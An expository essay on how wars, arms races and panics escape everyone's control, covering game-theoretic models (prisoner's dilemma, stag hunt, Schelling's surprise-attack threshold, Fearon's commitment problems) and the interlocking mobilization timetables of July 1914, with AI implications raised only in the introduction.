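# Escalation beyond anyone's control: 1914, arms races, financial panics and what they imply for AI

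## What it means for a process to escape everyone in it

In some wars, arms races and financial panics, capable and powerful people each acted for reasons that made sense individually, but together they produced an outcome that few or none of them wanted. A runaway process is a chain of reactions among several parties that none of them can stop by changing only its own conduct. Historians, economists and sociologists have all studied such chains. They are also among the central concerns of game theory, a branch of mathematics that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Game Theory* defines as the study of how interacting choices produce outcomes that perhaps none of the agents intended.

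Most of the evidence comes from three kinds of cases. In the summer of 1914, the murder of the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne led within six weeks to a war among Europe's great powers. In arms races, states build weapons because their rivals are building them. In financial panics, depositors or investors rush to withdraw or sell because they expect others to do so first. Two questions about AI depend on how one interprets these cases. The first is whether competition among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, could get out of control in the same way. The second is whether automated weapons and AI advice could make a military crisis harder to stop.

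### Three claims inside "out of control"

People who say that events got out of control usually treat three claims as one: nobody wanted the outcome, nobody acting alone could have stopped it, and each person could have acted differently but judged the consequences of doing so unacceptable. A case can support one of these claims and not the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence, so each has to be tested separately against July 1914, the arms races and the panics.

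To support the claim about wishes, a historian has to show how the participants ranked the possible outcomes beforehand, because the outcome itself is a poor guide to what they wanted. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) with an imaginary crowd of a hundred people. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he joins in, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, then the person with a threshold of 2, until all hundred are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the window still breaks but nobody follows. The two crowds want almost exactly the same things, yet a newspaper would report a radical mob in the first case and a lone vandal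 in the second.

An outcome can also be foreseen and still unwanted. The historian Holger Herwig (2011), in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, writes that the decision-makers of 1914 recognised the hazards of their choices. They could dislike the idea of a general war and still knowingly risk one. The political scientist Dale Copeland doubts that leaders in Berlin, at least, disliked the idea. In the forum *New Light on 1914?* (2017), by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, he argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia. If he is right, the claim that the war was unwanted fails for one of the main participants, however mechanical the later steps were.

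Testing the claim about power means asking what the others would have done if one party had held back. Plans, standing orders and commitments matter more for this question than diaries. Granovetter's crowd is a useful test because it looks like a stampede, yet almost anyone in it could have cut it short, since each step depends on a single person. If the person with threshold 50 refuses to join, the riot stops at fifty people. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes such cascades less sensitive to small changes in who is present, presumably because somebody eventually joins before their threshold is reached. In such a crowd, one person's restraint matters less, so the claim about power is stronger.

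To judge whether the alternatives to escalation were too harmful to choose, we can look at the options people considered and rejected, and at their reasons. The political scientist Jack Levy concluded that leaders in July 1914 had some room to manoeuvre, though not much, and that as the crisis went on they had fewer and fewer ways to manage it without risking serious harm to their interests. A leader who says he had no choice usually means that he disliked all his choices, and one can then ask whether the alternatives would have been as harmful as he thought.

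### Two games

Game theorists reduce the puzzle to two small tables. According to Econlib's *Prisoners' Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the first game, and the mathematician Albert Tucker formalised it. Two prisoners can each keep silent or confess, and if both confess, both do worse than if both had kept silent. Keeping silent counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing counts as defecting. The payoffs below come from *The Stag Hunt* by the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001). The first number in each cell goes to the player choosing the row and the second to the player choosing the column, and higher numbers are better.

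| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A player who defects gets 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other defects. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does, so both defect and each gets 2, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated.

The second game comes from a story in Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a deer, but if any of them runs off after a passing hare, the rest go hungry.

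| Stag hunt | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here nobody gains by deserting a partner who is going to stay, since a share of the stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3. But staying with a partner who deserts earns nothing, so neither of two hare hunters gains by switching alone. A hunter's best choice therefore depends on what he expects the other to do. If he thinks the other will stay with probability *p*, staying is worth 4*p* on average and the hare is worth 3, so he should stay only if *p* is above three quarters. At even odds, he should hunt the hare. The required confidence rises with the size of the party. If ten hunters must all stay, and each decides independently, each has to be about 97 percent sure of every one of the others.

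This is why promises and trust can solve the stag hunt. A promise can raise *p* above the threshold, and then both hunters want to keep their word. The prisoner's dilemma has no such threshold, because a player who is certain that the other will cooperate still gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, the economist Gary Charness (2000) had students in Barcelona play both games, letting one player in each pair send a written, non-binding message about his intended move. In the stag hunts, 86 percent of pairs reached the best outcome with a message, compared with 13 to 21 percent without one. In the prisoner's dilemma, 71 of 90 messages promised cooperation, but only 2 of the 90 pairs cooperated.

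The game theorist Robert Aumann had argued that promises should fail in some stag hunts too. Suppose a hare hunter does slightly better when the other player hunts stag, because he has less competition for hares. Then he wants the other to hunt stag whatever he plans to do himself, and he will promise to hunt stag either way, so the promise carries no information. Charness used payoffs of this kind and the promises still worked, although behaviour moved closer to Aumann's prediction when senders had to fix their move before writing the message. In an earlier experiment by Clark and colleagues, which Charness cites, players promised the better move 81 percent of the time but made it only 42 percent of the time.

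So talk helps in a stag hunt, but how much seems to depend on details. The students were also playing for only about ten dollars. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that cooperation depends mostly on how much a player loses if he cooperates and the other does not. A hunter who will starve if he misses one meal is likely to chase the hare even when he trusts his companions, and a state that a surprise attack could destroy is in much the same position.

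Players in a prisoner's dilemma need something that changes the payoffs. An authority outside the process can do this by penalising defection or by restraining everyone at once. Repetition can do it too. Skyrms supposes that after each round there is a 60 percent chance of another, and compares a player who always defects with one who cooperates until the other defects and never cooperates again. Two of these conditional cooperators expect 7.5 each over the whole series, while a constant defector who meets one expects 7. Two constant defectors expect 5 each, and a conditional cooperator who meets a constant defector expects 4. These totals turn the game into a stag hunt, where a player who trusts the other to cooperate does better by cooperating too. But repetition helps only if the players are likely to meet again, and in the forum by Jervis and colleagues, Jervis remarks that countries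 at the brink of war play the game once.

Officials sometimes write such rankings down. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, compared the outcomes if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and he favoured building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, and without that outcome in the comparison, building looks right in either game.

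### How one step leads to the next

The tables show why players can stay stuck in a bad outcome, but they show little about how players get there. Four more ideas help explain that.

In a security dilemma, what one side does to protect itself makes the other side less safe. Bars on a window protect a house without threatening the neighbors, but Jervis points out that the navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies, whatever the British intended.

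Positive feedback is a loop in which a change causes more change in the same direction. If a hunter voices doubts about his companions, they have reason to doubt him and become more likely to desert, which makes his own desertion more sensible. In the version with states, which Jervis called the "spiral model", governments that seek only security drive each other into competition. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* stresses that the dilemma varies a good deal between places and periods, even though states never have a world government above them, so a spiral has to be demonstrated in each case. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* objects more radically that both games are usually inadequate models of international conflict and that a security dilemma need not have the effects people ascribe to it. The tables leave out that governments move in turn, watch each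 other, bargain, and may rank the outcomes differently. The games are most useful for working out which facts one would have to know.

A tipping point is the share or probability of others acting above which each party does best to act too. In the stag hunt above, it is a one-in-four chance that the partner will desert. Jervis gives a larger example from the 1970s, the white residents of Rhodesia. He assumes that all of them would stay if most of the others did, but that in a mass departure everyone would want to leave early, because latecomers would get less for their property. A guarantee of fair payment to those who left would then make people more likely to stay. Jervis calls this a prisoner's dilemma with many players, but the preferences he describes are those of a stag hunt, so a guarantee could be enough even if nobody ever needed to claim it.

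Parts of a system are tightly coupled when a disturbance in one reaches the next before anyone can intervene. In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow contrasts a dam, where the failure of one component makes others fail, with a university, where somebody can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or reverse a mistaken decision. Tight coupling bears mainly on the claim about power, because it leaves people no time to act. It is also easy to overestimate. Many people expected computer failures to cascade through the world's systems at the start of 2000, but the failures that occurred stayed isolated. Perrow, whose theory had encouraged such worries, concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

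### Who put the players there

In the forum by Jervis and colleagues, Jervis recalls teaching the prisoner's dilemma on the first day of his introductory course on world politics. Attentive students found it disturbing, and occasionally one asked, "Who put the people in this situation?" He thought it a good question. The game takes the payoffs as given, but in history people's earlier actions helped to set them. Jervis suggests that Germany's conduct after the assassination may look reasonable for a country surrounded by enemies, but that its own earlier behaviour may have united those enemies against it. The claim about power can therefore hold for the last week of a crisis without holding for the decade before it. Anyone who studies only the final choices will miss the earlier point when it was still easy to choose differently.

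That is the case for studying structure, the arrangement of alliances, forces and deadlines within which people choose, though it is possible to rely on it too heavily. Levy and Vasquez's *The Outbreak of the First World War* describes structure as the source of the incentives and constraints that leaders face. It also raises a problem of timing, because many of the conditions that scholars blame for 1914, including rival alliances and intense strategic rivalries, had been in place for years. Europe went through crises in 1905, 1908–09, 1911 and 1912–13 without a general war, so an explanation of 1914 based on those conditions also has to explain why they did not produce one sooner.

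## How fear of being struck first can start a war that both sides want to avoid

Two governments can both prefer peace and still go to war if each believes the other is about to attack. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with the example of a burglary. An armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but the burglar may think the householder means to shoot, and so shoot first. The householder can work this out, which gives him a reason to fire, and the burglar can work that out too.

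Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He noted that business partners who could each run off with the firm's money have the same problem, as do gang members who suspect one another of talking to the police. He asked whether a temptation too weak to make anyone attack could grow, just because each side kept thinking about what the other was thinking, until both attacked. His answer was more qualified than the burglar story suggests.

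### How much suspicion it takes

Suppose two states can each wait or strike. A state's payoff is P if peace holds, F if it strikes first, M if both strike at once, and S if it is struck first. The table gives one state's payoffs, with two possible values for S.

| | Other waits | Other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | P = 10 | S = 0 or −6 |
| **Strike** | F = 8 | M = 2 |

These payoffs make the game a stag hunt. P is larger than F, so neither state would attack a rival that it knew would wait. M is larger than S, so each would rather strike than wait if it expected the other to strike.

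Let *q* be the probability, in one state's estimate, that the other will strike. Waiting is then worth (1 − *q*)P + *q*S on average, and striking is worth (1 − *q*)F + *q*M. Waiting is at least as good when

(1 − *q*)(P − F) ≥ *q*(M − S).

P − F is what a state loses by attacking a rival that would have waited, and M − S is what it loses by waiting for a rival that attacks. Solving for *q* gives the most suspicion a state can have and still do best to wait:

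*q* ≤ (P − F) / ((P − F) + (M − S)).

Schelling states the same condition as odds in a footnote. With S at 0, the limit is 2/(2 + 2), or 0.5, so a state waits unless it thinks an attack is more likely than not. With S at −6, the limit is 2/(2 + 8), or 0.2. Both states value peace as much as before and gain no more from a surprise attack, but a 30 percent suspicion of attack, which was harmless in the first case, is now enough to start a war. A stronger temptation to strike first also lowers the limit, which drops to about 0.06 if F rises from 8 to 9.5 while S stays at −6. Once F is larger than P, a state would attack even if it were certain the other would not, and the game has become a prisoner's dilemma.

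The formula also shows why Schelling cared so much about protecting weapons. If a state could hit back as hard after being struck first as it could in a simultaneous exchange, S would equal M, the limit would be 1, and the state would have no reason to hurry, however suspicious it was. He compared the nuclear powers to gunfighters in the Old West. Each man had an urgent reason to draw first because either could kill the other. If both had been sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would have gained by drawing early.

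Some of Schelling's conclusions contradict ordinary ideas of disarmament. Suppose that a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack to deter its enemy, and that each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. If the country starts with 200, the enemy must fire a little over 200 to bring it below 100. If it starts with 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. A treaty that allowed both sides more missiles could therefore make a surprise attack harder. Schelling also thought that a state might gain by visibly weakening its own ability to surprise an enemy, or by paying for the enemy's alarm system, just as one of two distrustful partners should buy the padlock for their shared vault if the other can't afford it.

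### Do doubts multiply?

In the formula, *q* is given, but Schelling also asked the harder question of what determines it. He first assumed that each side had a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, through error or irrationality, and that both sides knew both chances. With his payoffs, the limit was 50 percent. If each side's chance was 20 percent, both could see that waiting was still best, so the risk from each stayed at 20 percent. If one side's chance was 80 percent, the other would attack in self-defense, and the first, foreseeing this, would attack deliberately. He found that either the original risks were large enough to make someone attack, or the chain of "he thinks that I think" added nothing to them.

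Doubts did compound when he changed his assumption about how people respond to them. A nervous householder may become a little more likely to fire as he grows more frightened, which frightens the burglar and makes him more likely to fire too. A calm government with an imperfect warning system can behave in much the same way. Its radar may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane, and for a given budget the government can usually make one error rarer only by making the other more common. If it fears attack more, it will demand less evidence before it launches. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival reason to demand less evidence too.

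How far the risk of war rises depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. If each side's chance of attacking is 2 percent plus half of the other's chance, both settle at 4 percent. If each adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead, they settle at 20 percent, and if each adds all of it, the risk keeps climbing. Schelling's own model has the same kind of stability condition. He pointed out that both sides would gain from agreeing to be slower to fire, but that such a deal would be hard to enforce, because inspecting a radar station doesn't show how long its commanders will wait to be sure they are under attack.

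Four decades later, the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* how doubts can multiply between rational governments even without a warning system. They imagine two governments deciding whether to acquire new weapons. Each knows how strongly it objects to arming, on financial or moral grounds, but can only guess how strongly the other objects. A very few governments object so little that they would arm whatever the other did. Nearly all would prefer that neither armed, but any government would arm if it were sure that its rival would.

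A numerical example shows how the rare aggressive type affects everyone else. Suppose that being unarmed against an armed rival means a loss of 10, that arming alone brings a gain of 0.08, and that the cost of arming is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 8. Then 1 percent of possible governments would arm whatever their rival did. A government whose cost is slightly above 0.08 would not arm against a rival that was certain to stay unarmed, but it would arm if there were a 1 percent chance that the rival was armed. That raises the share that arms to about 2.2 percent. The higher risk leads governments with slightly higher costs to arm too, and the share rises to 3.8 percent and then 5.7 percent. By the fifteenth step, every possible government arms. The two leaders go through these steps in their reasoning, before either has acted, but the pattern is the same as in Granovetter's riot,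 where each person's joining is enough to bring in the next.

As with the riot, a gap in the sequence can stop the contagion. If nearly all the other governments had costs between 6 and 8, each would arm only if it thought its rival was at least about 60 percent likely to do so, and a 1 percent chance of facing an aggressor would lead almost none of them to arm. Baliga and Sjöström show that contagion also cannot occur if everyone knows one side's preferences.

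They also found that talk could reduce the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero if aggressive types were rare enough, even though nothing binds a government to what it says. In their solution, the governments most willing to arm call themselves doves, hoping to catch their rivals unarmed. Ordinary peaceful governments also call themselves doves, but sincerely. Governments with fairly low costs of arming call themselves hawks, because they care most about knowing what the other side will do. If both sides say they are hawks, neither arms. If one says hawk and the other says dove, both arm. If both say dove, they are usually ordinary governments and stay unarmed. A sincere dove that meets another self-declared dove knows it isn't facing one of the governments that call themselves hawks, and this breaks the chain of fear.

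This partly answers an objection by the political scientist James Fearon in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He thought it farfetched that two states that both preferred peace would fail to coordinate on it if coordination were the only problem, since they could talk. He also cited the political scientist Robert Powell's argument that Schelling's dynamic does not exist between rational adversaries. But rational governments can frighten each other into a bad outcome if they are unsure enough about each other's preferences. Still, Fearon seems right that talk should often prevent it. Baliga and Sjöström name two harder cases, where talk can do little. Reassurance will not repair a faulty warning system, and if striking first brings a large enough advantage, a government may want to attack even a rival whose promises it believes.

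### Promises that neither side can make

Fearon began from the fact that war destroys lives and wealth. Two states could avoid those losses by dividing whatever they dispute in line with their chances of winning a war. Part of his explanation for why they still fight was that they may be unable to promise credibly to keep to such a deal. He called this a commitment problem.

One case is preemptive war, in which one side attacks because it believes that the enemy is about to strike. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise not to. Repeated play can make cooperation possible in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't help here, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate in the next round.

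Suppose a war would cost each state a tenth of the value of what is in dispute, and whichever attacks first has a 70 percent chance of winning all of it. Each state can then expect 0.6 of the value from a surprise attack, so each will accept peace only if it receives at least 0.6, and the two shares would add up to more than the whole. Yet both would prefer an even split to a war in which they attacked at the same time, which would be worth 0.4 to each. If the attacker's chance of winning is only 55 percent, any division that gives each state at least 0.45 will hold. In general, no peaceful division can hold if attacking instead of defending improves a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war.

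Fearon doubted that leaders often face the extreme version, in which they believe one side would always want to attack, however they settled their disputes. He argued that even the leaders of 1914 did not reason like that, and that they had lived at peace with the same military technology before the crisis. He thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages make other disputes harder to settle, because they leave fewer deals that both sides would keep.

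A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects the balance of power to worsen later. In Fearon's model, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, although people often describe the motive as fear of a future attack. Suppose that two states dispute something worth 1 a year, that each values next year's benefits at nine-tenths of this year's, and that the winner of a war would keep the whole thing for good, which is worth 10. The declining state has a 50 percent chance of winning this year and a 40 percent chance from next year on, and war would do it damage worth 3. Fighting now is therefore worth 5 − 3, or 2. If it waits, fighting next year will be worth 4 − 3, or 1, and the rival can then leave it as little as 0.1 a year without provoking a war. Even if the rival gives up everything this year, waiting is worth 1 plus nine-tenths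 of 1, or 1.9, so the declining state attacks.

The rising state in this example would like to promise moderation, but both sides know that it will have no reason to keep the promise. This problem arises even though neither side is greedy, misinformed or afraid of a surprise attack. Talk therefore does not prevent war, though giving away some of the new strength might. Fearon suggests that this explains the old European practice in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. Powell (2006) later argued that preemptive and preventive wars share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. The shift comes from growth over years in a preventive war and from the advantage of striking first in a preemptive one.

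### A mistaken belief in the advantage of attacking

Leaders in a crisis act on the payoffs they believe they face. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera argued in *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984) that Europeans before 1914 had these badly wrong. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defense much stronger, as recent wars had shown, yet generals and civilians increasingly believed that attackers would win quickly. Ferdinand Foch, later a marshal of France, offered a proof that better guns favored the attacker. He reasoned that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders, and if everyone fires ten times a minute, the surplus grows to 10,000. But the ratio is two to one in both cases, and the calculation leaves out that the attackers are crossing open ground while the defenders are in trenches.

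Such a belief lowers the threshold for attacking just as a real first-mover advantage would, meaning a gain from acting before a rival rather than after it. Suppose defense is in fact so strong that striking first is worth 3 and being struck first is worth 1, while peace is still worth 10 and a simultaneous attack 2. A state should then strike only if it is more than 87.5 percent sure of being attacked. But if its leaders believe the earlier figures of 8 and −6, they will strike once they think the chance of being attacked is above 20 percent. If the rival's leaders make the same mistake, they really are more likely to attack, so each side's fear is partly justified even though the belief behind it is false.

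Van Evera expected such beliefs to do harm well before the final crisis. Leaders who think conquest is easy want more territory and tighter alliances, take more risks in diplomacy, and worry more about small changes in the balance of forces. They also keep more secrets. A government may hide its grievances and its plans to avoid provoking an attack, which leaves its rivals with less evidence that it means no harm. In his account, secrecy also makes surprise possible, and a state that can't act in secret gains nothing by trying to go first. The incentive to move first depends on how secretly a state can mobilize or attack, how far doing so would change the ratio of forces, and how much territory that change would let it take or hold.

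A real offensive advantage may not make war more common. Fearon points out that "offensive advantage" has several meanings. If it means that battles more often end in total victory or total defeat, attacking also becomes riskier, and cautious states may fight less. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states choosing how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, states are best off when defense has a large advantage, but as offense grows stronger, their welfare falls and then rises again. We therefore can't infer the danger of war directly from the state of military technology, though the generals of 1914 were still wrong about which side had the advantage.

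### How often it has happened

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for wars since 1816 that began because one side feared being struck first, and concluded that such preemptive wars almost never happen. According to the Carnegie Council, he found three: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea, and the Six Day War of 1967.

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, counted preemptive and preventive wars together and got a larger number. He used databases covering the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997, each with more than a thousand battle casualties. He classed a war as preemptive or preventive if a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. His best estimate was 29 percent, or about 23 wars, within a range of 19 to 33 percent. He could not separate the two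 types because the databases did not record how imminent the threat was. The narrower count of three preemptive wars would be about 4 percent of his 79. If both counts are roughly right, most of the wars in Lindley's category were preventive, which fits Fearon's impression that preventive motives are more common. Lindley's rule is crude, though, since a satisfied state can attack a dissatisfied one for other reasons.

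The formula suggests possible reasons why preemption is so rare. One is that *q* seldom gets high enough. The Carnegie Council notes that rivals can rarely tell whether each other's preparations are aggressive or defensive, and a government that is unsure will usually wait unless it expects a first strike to be devastating. Another is that *F* is lower than a purely military calculation would suggest. Fearon describes how the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, worried in July 1914 that if Germany looked like the aggressor, it would lose the support of the Social Democrats at home and turn British opinion against it.

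Reiter's count is strong evidence against the idea that any tense standoff between armed states can easily turn into war. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous the fear of being struck first is when the conditions for it are present, because it doesn't show how many crises met those conditions and ended peacefully. It also misses cases where the fear mattered without being the main cause, which is the role Fearon thought most plausible for it. The totals also depend on what counts as moving first. Van Evera includes a state that mobilizes its army only to avoid being late, if the mobilization sets off a war, even if the state doesn't want to fire the first shot. By that standard, a war can be preemptive without a surprise attack. His main example is the Russian mobilization of July 1914.

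## How the mobilization timetables of 1914 interlocked

The continental powers of Europe kept standing armies in 1914, but once mobilized, most of their soldiers would be reservists, who had done their military service and returned to civilian life. To mobilize, a government recalled these men, equipped them and moved its armies to the frontier on a prepared schedule. Whether mobilization could start a war without anyone firing a shot depended on how these schedules worked and how each country's schedule affected the others.

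### Moving an army by rail

A reservist who saw the mobilization posters travelled to his regiment's depot, where he received a uniform and a rifle. Officials meanwhile collected horses from farms and businesses. Once the regiment was complete, it boarded trains for a concentration area, a district behind the frontier where armies assembled before marching.

In Germany, ordinary trains and 700 special ones made the first journeys to the depots, and the military timetable took effect at midnight after the second day. According to Feldgrau, a website on German military history, planners had scheduled 20,800 mobilization trains during peacetime to carry 2,070,000 men, 118,000 horses and 400,000 tons of supplies over 20 days. Trains carrying mobilized units to the frontier began running on the evening of the fifth day and had moved most of the army by the fourteenth. *Railroads During Mobilization*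 puts the traffic across the Rhine at 563 trains a day, each with 54 cars.

Planners fixed all this months ahead because trains share track. Each train needs a path, which is a particular stretch of line at a particular time, and giving it a different path means moving any train already due there. Changing paths would have been hard, judging by the historian Barbara Tuchman's figures, reprinted in *The Railways of August 1914* (2014). Just one of Germany's 40 army corps needed 6,010 cars in 140 trains, plus another 140 trains for its supplies. A train crossed the Hohenzollern bridge in Cologne about every ten minutes, or 144 a day, so a single corps with its supplies would have filled the bridge for almost two days.

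The timetable had some slack. According to *Railroads Mobilization*, the trains averaged only 30 kilometers an hour, a speed planners chose so that a delay to one train would not disrupt the others. In autumn 1913 they began work on a timetable at 40 kilometers an hour, but it wasn't ready by August 1914.

Russia had longer distances to cover and poorer lines. According to Ham's *War by train timetable*, 27 percent of Russian lines had double track, against 38 percent in Germany and 43 percent in France. A single-track line in Russia carried 14 trains a day and a double-track line 32. If a Russian corps also needed 140 trains, it would have taken more than four days to pass along a double-track line and ten days along a single-track one. Russia drafted more than 7 million men in the first year of the war, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Railways (Russian Empire)* (2014).

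The dates of the first large offensives give a rough idea of how long each army needed.

| Army | First day of mobilization | First large offensive | Day of mobilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2 August | 14 August, Lorraine | 13th |
| Germany | 2 August | 18 August, Belgium | 17th |
| Russia | 31 July | 17 August, East Prussia | 18th |
| Austria-Hungary, against Russia | 4 August | 23 August, Galicia | 20th |

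Russia mobilized more slowly than its early attack suggests. It had promised France that it would attack early, and its first armies advanced while much of the rest of its forces were still on the way.

### Why one mobilization led to another

Germany's generals expected to fight France and Russia together. Alfred von Schlieffen, who headed the General Staff until the end of 1905, proposed sending most of the army around the French fortresses through Belgium and the Netherlands. Stein (2021) writes in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* that Schlieffen meant to destroy the French army southwest of Paris about forty days after mobilization and then turn the troops east. Nobody ever worked out the eastern half of the plan.

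Germany's plan to defeat France first depended on Russia mobilizing slowly. Schlieffen drew it up when defeat by Japan and a revolution had crippled the Russian army. From about 1910, German intelligence could see that Russia was learning to mobilize faster, and the General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest Germany would have little prospect of winning. Suppose that beating France takes 40 days and that Russia needs 45 days of preparation before it can threaten Berlin. If both countries start on the same day, Germany has five days to move its troops across the country, but if Russia starts five days earlier, Germany has no time to move them. A Russian head start was therefore dangerous to Germany even if no Russian soldier crossed the frontier.

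Austria-Hungary had a similar problem on a smaller scale. The sociologist Hamilton writes in *War Planning* that the army was to crush Serbia quickly and then move to Galicia, in the northeast, before the slower Russians arrived. If Russia mobilized early, many Austro-Hungarian troops would be on the wrong front. Van Evera quotes the French commander, Joseph Joffre, warning the cabinet that once Germany began preparing, France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists.

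Alliances connected these schedules. In the last week of the crisis, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, Schlieffen's successor, described the sequence in a memorandum to the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg. In *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, Moltke (1914) began with the eight Austro-Hungarian corps mobilized against Serbia. Russia was preparing twelve corps in reply, so Austria-Hungary would have to mobilize the other half of its army. That would make a clash with Russia inevitable and oblige Germany to mobilize in support of its ally. Russia would then mobilize its remaining districts and call on France, and, he wrote, "the mutual destruction of the civilized states of Europe can begin."

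Moltke was arguing for a decision, and he left out the points where a government could have stopped. Austria-Hungary, for instance, could have halted in Serbia. But he was right that, at each step, a government that waited while its neighbor prepared would be worse off if war came.

Van Evera found that leaders usually described a lead of one to three days in mobilizing as significant. But the Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, thought at one point in the crisis that Germany could mobilize two or three days after Russia and Austria-Hungary and still finish first, though at other times he too wanted to move early.

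### Why German mobilization meant war

The Russian, French and Austro-Hungarian armies could all have mobilized and then waited in their concentration areas while diplomats talked, though at great expense and some risk. The German army couldn't, because its plan sent the first troops across a frontier almost as soon as mobilization began.

Moltke had created much of this difficulty himself. He dropped Schlieffen's planned march through the Netherlands so that Germany could trade through a neutral country if Britain blockaded it. This squeezed the German right wing into a narrow corridor past the Belgian fortress of Liège, which controlled the railway junction, bridges and tunnels that the advance needed. Moltke thought he could take them intact only by surprise, before the Belgians fortified the gaps between the forts. Units of the standing army would therefore attack at once, without waiting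 for the reservists.

Gavin, in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, calls Germany's war plans an open secret by 1914. That was true of the attack through Belgium, but not of the rush on Liège. Van Evera writes that the planners kept this part secret from Bethmann Hollweg, the navy minister Tirpitz and possibly even the Kaiser. According to Stein, the civilian leaders had explicitly approved the army's operational planning. So Bethmann knew that a war with Russia would begin in the west, but apparently not that mobilization would leave him almost no time for diplomacy.

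Foreign governments knew less about Liège, but some understood the general danger. On 25 July the British ambassador in St Petersburg, George Buchanan, warned the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, that if Russia mobilized, Germany would probably declare war at once rather than just mobilize in return. After this, Sazonov could not have thought that mobilizing was a safe way to apply pressure, though he may have hoped that a limited mobilization would be.

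### From the ultimatum to the German decision

At six in the evening on 23 July, the Austro-Hungarian minister in Belgrade gave Serbia an ultimatum with a 48-hour deadline. The first telegram in the Russian Government's *The Russian Orange Book* (1914) reports that the Serbian finance minister received it because the prime minister was away. Russian ministers learned the terms on 24 July, little more than a day before the deadline.

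They met that day and again on 25 July, and decided to support Serbia and begin preparing for war. The preparations stopped short of mobilization. The army recalled troops from summer camps and readied frontier fortresses so that a later mobilization would go faster. The orders went out by telegraph between 4 p.m. on 25 July and 3:26 a.m. the next day, and the Russians tried to keep them secret. Berlin received its first reports early on 26 July, but German intelligence did not conclude that the preparations were real until 4 p.m. on 27 July. France had also begun quiet measures on 25 July, which Germany seems to have taken about two days to notice.

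Serbia accepted most but not all of the demands, and Austria-Hungary ordered mobilization against it on the evening of 25 July and declared war on 28 July. Sazonov now wanted to threaten Austria-Hungary without threatening Germany. He had some reason to think this possible, since the German foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, had told the British ambassador in Berlin on 27 July that Germany would not mobilize if Russia mobilized only in the south. On 28 July, Russia announced that it would mobilize the next day, but only against Austria-Hungary.

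Russia's generals then told their civilian superiors that they had no plan for a partial mobilization. Sazonov had announced the policy without knowing this. The generals said that improvising one would disrupt the railway timetables so badly that the army could not carry out a general mobilization afterwards. If Germany attacked in the meantime, they warned, the northern frontier would be open.

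Moltke warned Bethmann in a memorandum that Germany's position was getting worse daily as Russia and France prepared. One edition of the German documents dates the memorandum to 29 July, while other historians date it to 28 July. On 29 July Jagow told the Russians that even a partial mobilization would compel Germany to mobilize, the opposite of what he had said two days earlier. The German ambassador in St Petersburg delivered a similar warning. The warnings strengthened the argument for mobilizing everywhere instead of making the Russians stop, since a partial mobilization no longer seemed likely to keep Germany out.

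Tsar Nicholas II approved a general mobilization that day. In the evening General Dobrorolsky, who headed the army's mobilization section, was at the central telegraph office in St Petersburg, about to send the order, when he received instructions to hold it back. The Tsar had read a conciliatory telegram from the Kaiser and decided to allow only the mobilization against Austria-Hungary. His decision delayed the general mobilization of Europe's largest army by about twenty hours.

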